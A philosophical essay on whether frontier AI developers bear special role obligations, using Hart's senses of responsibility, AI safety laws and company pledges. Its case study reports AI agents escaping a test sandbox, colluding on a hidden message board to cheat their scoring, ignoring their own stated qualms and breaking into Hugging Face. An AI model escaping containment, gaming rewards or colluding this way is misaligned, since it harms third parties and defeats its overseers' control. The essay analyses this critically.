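# Role responsibility and special obligations of those who create dangerous capabilities

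## What the question is and what ordinary people already owe

People who build a technology that could kill on a large scale may owe the rest of the world more than ordinary people do. The question arises for nuclear physics, research on pathogens and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. It is especially stark for artificial intelligence, the main present case, because the makers of the technology say it might kill everyone and still keep building it.

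In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two leading AI companies, resigned and accused both of gambling with people's lives. Researchers had left AI companies with such warnings before, but this time senior staff who were staying at Anthropic confirmed some of the charge, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting an AI system to try to do what people would think right), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A colleague, Samuel Marks, speaking only personally, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Marks said companies keep developing AI because of commercial pressure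 and the fear that less responsible competitors would develop it instead.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would stand up to investors if he had to stop development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the idea that development is a gamble. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build, unlike the fixed odds of a die, and that a careful company can lower it for the whole industry. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. Even if both men are sincere, their statements leave open what such a company owes to people who merely live in the same world as its products.

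A dangerous capability is something a technology can do, or lets its users do, that could cause deaths or destruction on a large scale. A capability can be dangerous even if nobody intended it or knows it exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also warns that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous capability may go undetected before release. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, where "general-purpose" means able to do a wide variety of tasks. The duties discussed here belong to the company as an organisation, and how to divide blame among its staff, executives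 and investors is a separate problem.

### Whether the danger is real

The case for taking extinction seriously starts from how developers make these systems. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, calls them grown more than designed. Developers repeat a simple optimisation step on an enormous amount of computing power, and get a system whose overall behaviour nobody can fully describe. Training rewards good conduct in the situations it covers, but the system may not behave well in others. Developers check for this partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable. Meanwhile AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, so a system with aims nobody chose could become too capable for people to control. Such a system could cause extinction without malice because,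 as an essay by Altman quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues, most goals could make use of resources that humans now use. People could also use AI to make weapons, such as an engineered disease. Loss of control is no longer wholly hypothetical. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) lists break-ins at outside organisations by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The OpenAI agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face did only slight damage, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that more capable agents with equally bad aims could have caused a catastrophe.

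Critics dispute this on several grounds. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Scribner (2026) in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Scribner also notes that a rogue system would need to get far better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. The *International AI Safety Report* judged the systems of its day incapable of causing humanity to lose control, though it came out months before the summer's break-ins. Bengio and colleagues also thought it plausible that a lack of data or energy would cause progress to slow or level off before 2030, but Amodei describes drastic acceleration in the months since, which weakens that reassurance. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill others than of AI that kills everyone.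 Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Both may be right about where attention should go, but neither objection has much bearing on how likely extinction is.

The probabilities people quote need careful handling because they measure different things. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years. Amodei's much-repeated 10 to 25 percent is for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", with no deadline, and it includes failures by people and governments as well as by machines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarises a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity.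 The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2 percent. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites an estimate of about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN that anyone giving such numbers is making a wild guess.

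The figures are therefore poor measurements of the danger. They are much better evidence of what the makers believe, which matters a good deal for questions of duty. A company whose senior staff think there is a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone cannot reason about its obligations as LeCun might, even if LeCun turns out to be right.

### What everyone owes already

Some conduct by creators of dangerous capabilities would be wrong even if creators had no special obligations. Everyone owes certain duties to everyone else, whatever their position and whatever they have done. Philosophers call these natural duties, though "general duties" is a plainer name. Three matter most for dangerous technology: not to harm others, to take reasonable care when one's activities put others at risk, and to help when helping is easy.

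A general duty can look like a special obligation when only one person is in a position to act on it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, you know that somebody has poisoned the drink of the person next to you at a bar. You must warn her because she is a person in danger, and anyone in your place would have the same duty. It falls to you alone only because nobody else in the room knows about the poison. Likewise, someone far from a river who could save a drowning swimmer by pressing a button would have the same duty to help as someone standing on the bank.

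The same general duty can also require very different amounts of effort from different people. A cyclist and the driver of a petrol tanker both have to take care on the road, but the driver must do far more because a lapse would do far more damage. An accountant who has read about the risks of AI has to refrain from using a chatbot to plan an attack, and should pass on a warning if she receives one, but there is little else she can easily do. A frontier AI developer trains the models, sees the test results first and decides what to release, so ordinary care on its part plausibly includes serious testing, strong safeguards and prompt warning when something goes wrong.

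Developers of dangerous capabilities clearly must do more than bystanders, but that alone does not show that they have any duty bystanders lack. The duties everyone has may simply require more of developers because of their unusual position.

### Special obligations

A special obligation is a duty that someone has because of a role, a promise, a relationship or a past act. The encyclopedia contrasts the poisoned drink case with one in which you have promised to remind a friend, whenever she starts to drink alcohol, that she has given it up for Lent. Your promise is part of the reason you have this duty, not just something that puts you in a good position to help. A stranger on the next stool who knew about her vow would not have the duty.

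A rough test for a developer's special obligations is to imagine a stranger who wakes up with the developer's knowledge and complete control of its models, but who has built nothing, promised nothing and accepted no post. Whatever the stranger would owe comes from general duties, and anything more that the developer owes is a special obligation. The test is rough because it assumes that knowledge and control are mere circumstances, while having built the models is morally different. The encyclopedia notes this difficulty: anyone who believes in special obligations has to explain which positions and past acts create new duties, and why being well placed to prevent a harm does not.

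People usually owe special obligations to a few others, as parents do to their children, doctors to their patients, and people who make promises to those they promise. But an extinction risk threatens everyone alive, and almost none of them agreed to it, so a developer who creates one would owe its extra duty to everyone. The standard definition allows this, since it says only that special obligations need not be owed to all. The duty would be special only because of who bears it, since no favoured group benefits from it.

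That changes the force of two objections set out by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. The distributive objection is that if I owe more to my friends and family, strangers in greater need may get less merely because they aren't close to me. This has little force against a duty to protect everyone from one's own technology, because that duty leaves nobody out. The voluntarist objection is that people shouldn't have to bear extra burdens they never took on. It is strongest against duties people are born into, such as those to a country or a parent, whereas companies choose to train frontier models. Yet a strict voluntarist, who thinks only a promise or contract can create such duties, can reply that choosing to build something is different from choosing to owe the world something because of it. Defenders of creators' duties have to answer that reply, either by finding a commitment in what developers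 have said and done or by arguing that some acts create duties whether or not the agent accepts them.

Reductionists hold that every special obligation is a general duty applied in a particular setting. On this view, I should look after my friend because I should keep faith with those who trust me, or protect those who are vulnerable to me, and friendship is merely one setting where these principles apply. Most philosophers who write on the subject now disagree, mainly because they think reductionism misdescribes ordinary moral life, in which people help a friend because she is a friend. That argument is hard to extend to AI. A developer in San Francisco and a farmer in Bolivia have no relationship that either of them values, so a creator's special duty cannot be justified in the same way as duties to friends or family. If such a duty exists, it must rest on something about creating a danger,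 or about the position of those who create it.

### Three claims that need separate arguments

Critics of AI companies often argue that because these companies built the technology, they owe us more and are worse than anyone else if it goes wrong. This argument fails to separate the claims that creators have extra duties, that those duties are more demanding than other people's, and that breaking them deserves heavier blame. These claims are easy to confuse because the word "responsible" can express any of them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of the word.

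An extra duty need not be demanding. The promise about Lent creates a special obligation, but keeping it takes only a sentence, and the obligation gives way if keeping it would mean leaving the poisoned stranger unwarned. Most defenders of special obligations think other duties can outweigh them, and W. D. Ross, the moral philosopher most closely associated with this view, offered no rule for the weighing. So even a successful argument that AI developers have a duty of their own would not settle how demanding that duty is. It might require them to publish their test results, or it might require them to give up a product worth billions. The second conclusion needs an argument about how much a maker must sacrifice for other people's safety.

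How much blame an agent deserves depends not only on the duty it broke but also on what it knew, what else it could have done and what pressure it was under. A lifeguard has to swim out through rough water to a drowning child, while a sunbather who swims poorly may stay on the sand and throw a lifebelt. If the lifeguard has a heart attack halfway there, he fails to meet the more demanding duty, but nobody should blame him. If the sunbather has the lifebelt at her feet and keeps filming instead of throwing it, she deserves severe blame, though she has broken only the general duty to help when helping is easy.

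Someone could therefore reject special obligations altogether and still judge AI developers harshly. If Hubinger's estimate reflects what Anthropic's leaders believe, and if going ahead on that belief is unreasonable, then the ordinary duty of care together with their knowledge might be enough for serious blame. Conversely, a developer could have duties that nobody else has, fail to meet them through an honest and unavoidable mistake, and deserve very little blame. The first claim requires a source for the duty, and the candidates are role, profession, having caused the danger, and power combined with knowledge. The second depends on costs, and the third on the developer's state of mind and alternatives, so evidence that settles one claim may not settle the other two.

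## Four senses of responsibility: role, cause, liability and capacity

Hart wrote eight essays on responsibility and remarked in several of them that the word has more than one meaning. According to *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'* (Boxer, 2014), he attempted a full account only in the eighth, which he reprinted in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). Hart's list of four is not definitive. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg listed ten or eleven senses in the same decade, according to *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (Gardner, 2008). But Hart's four are enough to sort out most claims about AI companies.

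Hart starts with a story about a sea captain, which Johnson gives in full in *Responsibility*. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. On his last voyage he got drunk every night, and he was responsible for the loss of the ship with all aboard. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He always maintained that exceptional winter storms were responsible for the loss. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, a civil court held him responsible for the loss of life and property, and Hart adds that he is morally responsible for many deaths. These statements can all be true, even the one about the storms, because "responsible" has several senses.

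### What each sense means

Role responsibility consists of the duties attached to a distinctive place or office in a social organisation, either to provide for other people's welfare or to advance the organisation's aims. The captain had these duties before he left port and would have had them even if the voyage had gone perfectly. A simple test is whether a duty would pass to the next person in the post. If the captain had fallen ill and the first mate had taken command, the mate would have acquired the duty to keep the passengers safe.

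Causal responsibility means having been a cause of an outcome, and it applies to storms and faulty parts as well as to people. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, recommend the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Conditions such as the storm, the captain's drunkenness and the absence of anyone else fit to steer were together enough to sink the ship. If they would not have been enough without the drunkenness, the drunkenness was a cause. The storm passes the same test, so the captain was right that the weather was a cause, but wrong to think that this stopped his drunkenness from being one too.

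Liability responsibility means being properly open to blame, punishment or a demand for compensation, and the test depends on which of these is in question. Porter and colleagues set out the usual legal conditions in common-law countries. A criminal court generally requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Johnson proposes three conditions for moral blame: the person was able to understand and control what he did, he did something he was not supposed to do, and doing it caused some harm.

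Johnson's last condition seems too strict. Suppose the captain had drunk as much every night but the weather had stayed fine. His passengers would have had no losses to sue over, but they could still have blamed him for what he risked. A developer whose technology has not yet caused a catastrophe may likewise already deserve blame for how it has risked one.

Capacity responsibility means having the understanding, reasoning and self-control that an agent needs before anyone can fairly hold it liable for anything. When the doctors examined the captain, they tested whether he could understand what his situation required and control his conduct accordingly. They did not need to know what had happened to the ship. Capacity in this sense is different from power, because a delirious captain may still be in command of the ship.

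### Inferences that fail

Causing a harm is not enough for blame. The storm helped to sink the ship, but nobody can blame a storm. A person can also cause harm without being to blame. Johnson gives the example of a driver who runs a stop sign because she is having a heart attack. Her failure to stop caused the accident, but she may be entirely blameless. Even so, it is tempting to infer blame from causation. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England, which runs the English health service, advises people who investigate accidents to patients to avoid the word "cause" because listeners take it to imply blame.

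Holding the role isn't enough to make someone blameworthy either. A sober captain might maintain his ship, study the forecasts and still lose the ship to a storm that no seamanship could have survived. He had the same duties as Hart's drunkard and also lost his ship, but he fulfilled those duties and has nothing to apologise for. He can rightly blame the weather, an excuse that fails for the drunkard.

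A sane adult passenger asleep in her cabin has capacity responsibility, but she had nothing to do with the loss of the ship. Capacity makes someone a candidate for blame in general. To blame her for this loss, one would also have to show that something she did or failed to do fell below a standard. The drunken captain is an easy case because he had a duty, could have kept it and broke it, and people died as a result.

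### How the senses connect

In *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (2011), the philosopher Nicole Vincent distinguishes six concepts of responsibility, adding two to Hart's four. One is virtue responsibility, the trait we mean when we call someone a responsible person. Hart uses this sense in his story (the captain "was not a responsible person") but leaves it off his list. The other is outcome responsibility, which in her scheme means that a result is properly attributed to a particular agent. Other philosophers use the term to mean being responsible for the results of one's acts even without fault, an idea that matters for compensation.

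Vincent's larger contribution is to explain how the concepts depend on one another. An agent's capacities affect what we can say it did and which duties we can fairly give it. Causal and role responsibility together determine outcome responsibility. Causal responsibility isn't enough by itself because every outcome has too many causes. The shipwreck also required a storm, a shipbuilder and an owner who hired a drunk. We hold the captain responsible for the loss because keeping the ship safe was his job. Outcome and virtue responsibility then determine what burdens he should bear, so a captain with a long record of carelessness may deserve heavier burdens than one who lapsed once.

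Vincent uses "role" broadly, to include duties that come from a person's moral position as well as from an office, so a passer-by who drops a match in a barn can be responsible for the fire. An AI developer that broke a role responsibility in her sense may therefore have broken a special obligation or only a duty that everyone has.

Her scheme also helps to locate disagreements. At some points people have to set a standard as well as establish facts: how much incapacity excuses, which duties go with a position, and what burdens someone should bear for a failure. Two people could agree on how much the captain drank and still disagree about how much a captain owes his passengers, and more evidence about the voyage would not settle that disagreement.

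### Having to answer and being to blame

Antony Duff, in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), divides holding someone responsible into two stages. For example, a woman comes home to find that a man has driven into her parked car. She shouldn't blame him at once, since it may not have been his fault, but she can expect him to explain himself, and she can criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. He is already answerable for the damage, but he becomes liable to blame only if he has no adequate explanation.

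Duff distinguishes justifications, excuses and denials of responsibility. The driver might justify what he did by saying that he swerved to avoid a small boy. He might offer the excuse that the steering failed although he had maintained the car. Or he might deny that he was responsible at all, because someone else was driving or because an unforeseeable fit had left him unconscious. Justifications and excuses admit that he has something to answer for, and either can fail. Swerving to avoid a snail is no justification. Steering failure is a poor excuse if he never had the car checked, because he can then be blamed for that neglect.

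Duff argues that in ordinary morality, people must answer even for harm they caused by innocent accident. In criminal law, the prosecution usually has to prove a guilty state of mind as well as the act before the defendant must answer for it. Some British statutes are closer to the moral rule. Once the prosecution has proved that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food, she can escape conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions. Critics object that this makes innocent people prove their innocence. Duff replies that defendants who plead self-defence already have to produce some evidence for it, and few people find that unfair.

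When a dangerous technology causes harm, its developer owes an explanation even before anyone has shown that the developer was careless. The developer usually has the records, so a rule that required outsiders to prove everything would reward it for withholding information.

### Adapting the scheme to AI

Porter and colleagues rework Hart's list for harms that involve AI systems. They keep role, cause and legal liability, but replace capacity with moral responsibility because they assume that the people involved have the capacity. An outcome is morally attributable to an agent if the agent caused it, could have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. The agent is also morally accountable, and so deserves resentment or blame, if in causing the outcome it fell short of a moral duty or of the general standard of care that people owe each other.

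Porter and colleagues apply these senses to individual people, institutions and AI systems. An AI system can cause things and have tasks, but in their view it can't have duties or deserve blame. Institutions can have duties and deserve blame, since the law treats them as persons and most philosophers who discuss the matter treat them as moral agents. Porter and colleagues therefore reject any talk of transferring moral responsibility from a company to its software.

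### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of its own models, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped the environment that should have isolated them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a test, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common motive was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat. In November, California sued OpenAI.

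OpenAI's causal responsibility is hard to dispute. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it ran these tests without all the safeguards it puts on released models. It later found that the instructions and software surrounding its public product can make the models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure, and that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Training may also have contributed, since models had sometimes earned rewards after using forbidden methods, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents and flaws in other companies' software were also causes, but OpenAI is still causally responsible, just as the captain is when a storm also contributes.

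The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that AI developers must work safely and openly "like any business", a duty that isn't specific to their role. The complaint also relies on OpenAI's assurances that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight. These assurances are closer to promises and might create a special obligation, but California uses them mainly to argue that the company misled people. Its case can therefore succeed whether or not frontier AI developers have duties specific to their role.

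OpenAI had to answer for the attack whether or not it was at fault, and officials soon demanded answers. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena in August, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* records a coalition's joint demand. How well OpenAI has answered is disputed. It published a long technical report and gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts. California alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with publicly available material and redacted documents, and that it refused to give full details of the incidents it knew about. If that is true, it is a separate fault, like the driver's shrug, even if OpenAI had a good excuse for the break-in.

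The company has several possible excuses. The agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about, and the people who handled an earlier security incident in July did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. But a team inside OpenAI had seen an agent using the board in late May, and the staff on call let the test continue after a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. An organisation can hardly plead ignorance of what one of its own teams had seen, unless it had a decent system for passing warnings on and the system failed through bad luck. OpenAI conceded that it was able to act when it wrote, in a passage of the technical report that Axios quotes, that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. It came close to conceding a breach when it wrote in its own summary that they "should have".

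In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri offers another defence, that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but it is a weak excuse, because people are no safer when every lab has the same problem. The excuse would be stronger if no lab could have prevented such an attack with reasonable care, but OpenAI's own findings about its missing safeguards count against that.

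California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Porter and colleagues treat liability as arising only after harm, but the state's main legal theory, that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, also covers a continuing danger to the public. The California Attorney General says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and blames a culture that puts growth before safety. In Vincent's terms, that is an allegation about virtue responsibility. It does not help prove that OpenAI caused this attack, but it is a reason for a heavier penalty if the company was at fault.

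### Whether the agents could be responsible

Some of the agents behaved as though they understood that the attack was wrong. OpenAI reports that one read the message board, called the others' actions clearly unethical and declined to take part. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused, then carried on when a fellow agent posted a go-ahead it had no authority to give.

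How much this shows depends on what capacity consists of. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, philosophers who follow Kant emphasise the ability to act on reasons, while those who follow Hume emphasise moral feelings such as shame and sympathy. The agents that refused stated a moral reason and acted in line with it, which is some evidence of capacity on the Kantian view but very little on the Humean one, because a written remark about ethics is poor evidence of feeling. On either view, capacity probably comes in degrees, as it does in children.

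Porter and colleagues deny that AI systems are moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do. The refusals make that harder to assert flatly, since some agents joined in and others held back. But runs of a model can differ without any choice being involved, just as rolls of dice do. The hundredfold effect of the surrounding instructions and software also suggests that these models had little stable self-control. On this evidence, the agents had some of the understanding that capacity responsibility requires, but it is doubtful that they had enough control to deserve blame.

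If the agents lacked capacity, OpenAI cannot pass the blame to them, and saying "the model went rogue" describes the accident but doesn't excuse it. OpenAI isn't necessarily to blame either, because a harm can occur without anyone being at fault, which philosophers discuss as a "responsibility gap". But if the agents couldn't restrain themselves, OpenAI owed more care in containing them, just as the owner of a dog that can't restrain itself needs a better fence.

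If the agents did have capacity, that would excuse OpenAI less than one might expect. Two people can both be fully to blame for one burglary, and an employer who sends out workers it knows to be unreliable is still to blame even if the workers should have known better. OpenAI's liability therefore depends mainly on its own conduct, which a court can judge without settling whether an AI system is a moral agent.

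### The argument for heightened culpability

With the senses separated, the critics' case for blaming makers more heavily than others needs five steps:

1. The developer of a dangerous capability has a duty to protect others from it, and this duty rests on a special ground, such as its role or the fact that it created the danger.
2. The developer breached that duty.
3. The breach was unexcused: the developer had the capacity and the opportunity to comply, and it knew or should have known what was at stake. Nor did it have a justification.
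4. An unexcused breach of a duty with this special ground is worse than an otherwise similar breach of a general duty.
5. Therefore the developer deserves more blame than someone without the special ground who failed in an otherwise similar way.

California could win its whole case without proving this conclusion. A judgment against OpenAI might show that the company broke a duty without a good excuse, but it would be a duty that any business has. The suit doesn't require premise 4, and critics of AI companies rarely argue for it.

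Premise 4 has some plausibility. Johnson describes a night guard at a bank who forgets to check a door, so a burglar gets in. Suppose instead that the guard and a passing customer both notice the door is unlocked. Either could easily lock it, but neither bothers. The guard's failure seems worse, probably because the bank relied on him and took no other precautions. Someone who doubts premise 4 could reply that the guard broke two duties, one he shared with the customer and one that came with his job, and that neither breach is worse in itself. The two accounts differ little in this case. But both depend on the bank's reliance on the guard, and it isn't obvious that people who have never used an AI model rely on its developer in that way.

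A developer that knows its technology could kill millions deserves more blame for carelessness than one that has no idea, but premise 3 already accounts for that knowledge. Using it again to support premise 4 would count the same fact twice and make the verdict too harsh. A fair comparison is with the stranger from the rough test for special obligations, who has the developer's knowledge and control but not its history. If the stranger ignores the same warnings, with the same harm to everyone else, a defender of premise 4 has to explain why the developer's failure is worse. The explanation can't be the developer's knowledge or control, because the stranger has both.

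## Whether developing frontier AI is a role with duties of its own

If developing frontier AI is a role that carries duties, as a ship captain's does, then the companies doing it have duties that outsiders lack. This is the first premise of the argument for blaming them more heavily. Philosophers disagree about how a role can create duties at all, and whether developing frontier AI is such a role depends partly on the answer.

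### Where a role's duties get their force

Much of the debate starts from Michael Hardimon's 1994 article "Role Obligations". Simmons (2000) reports in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* that Hardimon takes a role obligation to be a moral requirement attached to an institutional role. The role's function determines what the obligation requires, and the role itself is the reason it binds. A bus driver must stick to her route because buses exist to take people where they expect to go, and this duty binds her because she is the driver. Hardimon counts being a sister or a citizen as a role too. He rejects what he calls the standard view, that people owe only what they signed up for. That view easily explains a driver's duties but not a sister's. He thinks it misdescribes even paid jobs, because it ignores how people identify with what they do. For example, a driver who thinks of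 herself as a driver decides to finish her route without consulting her contract.

Simmons replies by defending a version of the standard view, on which an institution cannot create moral duties just by having a role with rules. The duties must come from consent or from a moral principle that would hold without the institution. Suppose the residents of a street elect a neighbour as night watchman without asking him. It is clear what a watchman should do, but the neighbour has no duty to do it. If he accepts the post, his acceptance creates the duty.

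Hardimon's view is most plausible for families, where people do not choose their roles. But Simmons's view does not exempt AI developers, because a company that chooses to enter the field may have consented to the duties of the role, provided that the role has definite duties.

Stefan Sciaraffa defends the identification part of Hardimon's idea. He argues that people who identify with a role gain meaning and self-determination by living up to it. He combines this with fair play, the principle that those who benefit from a shared scheme should do their part, to conclude that they have a moral duty to do what the role requires. The argument suits a devoted nurse better than an AI company. It would bind developers that take safety to heart but exempt those that don't, which seems backwards.

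In *Morality and Role Obligations*, Moreau doubts that one explanation accounts for the duties of every role. She understands an institution broadly, as a set of practices that puts people in publicly recognised positions, with or without written rules. Some role duties make a vague duty definite. For example, everyone ought to help people in need, and a tax system turns part of that duty into a sum each taxpayer owes. Other role duties come from the stories a culture tells. Métis harvesters, who regard the animals they hunt as their equals, must offer tobacco in exchange for an animal's life.

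Moreau's example of an army officer bears more directly on AI. The officer alone knows the details of the mission, she makes the decisions, and her soldiers must obey her. Because the army has put them in her charge, she owes them more care than people ordinarily owe each other, and she cannot pass this duty to a bystander better placed to carry it out. The duty does not depend on whether the war is just. Even if she rightly decides to stop fighting, she still has to lead her soldiers to safety and explain her decision to them.

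Peter Cane reaches a related view from public law in *Role Responsibility* (2016), arguing that the role responsibility of public institutions rests on authority and power rather than on the physical and mental capacities that philosophers usually start from. On this view, a minister answers for her department because her office puts her in charge of it, and Cane remarks that doing one's personal best may not be enough. Critics of frontier developers could draw on both Moreau and Cane, since these developers have a great deal of power over other people. However, both writers explain duties that come with power conferred by an institution, and it is not obvious that any institution has conferred power on OpenAI or Anthropic.

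### The position that legislators have defined

Several legislatures have defined the role, which is the best evidence that it exists. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois have adopted the same two thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a different term, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and a lower computing threshold.

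| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | Much as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, and registration | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
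| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Registration from January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |

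The three American laws target catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that happens in certain ways, such as when a model helps someone make a weapon or escapes its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what they do about them. In California they must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and must not punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

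These duties are narrower than they first appear. SB 53 does not limit how much risk a developer may take. It requires the developer to have thresholds and describe them, but the developer chooses where to set them. The civil penalties for breaking the safety rules, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. Most incidents count as critical only if somebody is hurt or a catastrophe occurs. The break-in at Hugging Face did only slight damage, so it would probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The European duty to mitigate systemic risks is more demanding on paper because it covers the risk itself as well as how the developer describes it.

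New York's RAISE Act is nearly ready for use. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and fines will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Registration has opened and the attorney general has announced a unit to enforce the Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The office that will receive incident reports is still small and made its first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

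Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer may not develop or run a frontier model in the state from January 2027 unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The framework and audit requirements follow a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents. But the audit tests whether companies comply with their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

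Moreau's tax example suggests that these laws can create moral duties as well as legal ones. Everyone who handles something dangerous should warn others when it goes wrong, but there is no moral reason to prefer a deadline of 72 hours to one of 15 days. Once a legislature sets the deadline, a developer in that state has a definite duty where before it had a vague one. Simmons could accept this, since the duty still gets its force from the general duty of care and whatever reasons people have to obey a decent law, not from the role itself. If Congress overrode SB 53, as the Act itself allows for, California developers would lose the 15-day deadline but would still have a moral duty to warn people.

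The state has come to rely on developers, which is a stronger argument for a role. California has no inspectors who test each model before release. It leaves the testing to the company and asks for a summary, and the legislature acknowledges in its findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. A developer is therefore in a position similar to that of the bank's night guard, whose lapse seemed worse than a customer's because the bank relied on him.

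### What developers have promised

Promises might give developers special obligations even if they have no role. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another party's interests first. OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and help it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

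Developers have largely kept the promise to publish. SB 53's findings state that the major companies had adopted frameworks before the law required them, although not all reported enough to protect the public. Developers have been worse at keeping more demanding promises. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first check that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and would disclose the change publicly. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. It dropped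 that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

Anthropic's argument may be right about the consequences, but it fits poorly with how promises work. Coming to think that keeping a promise to you would do no good doesn't release me from it. You have to release me, or something has to outweigh the promise, and even then I may owe you something for breaking it. The companies could answer that they never made promises in this sense, but announced policies that included procedures for changing them. SB 53 treats frameworks the same way. A large developer must comply with its framework, but it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

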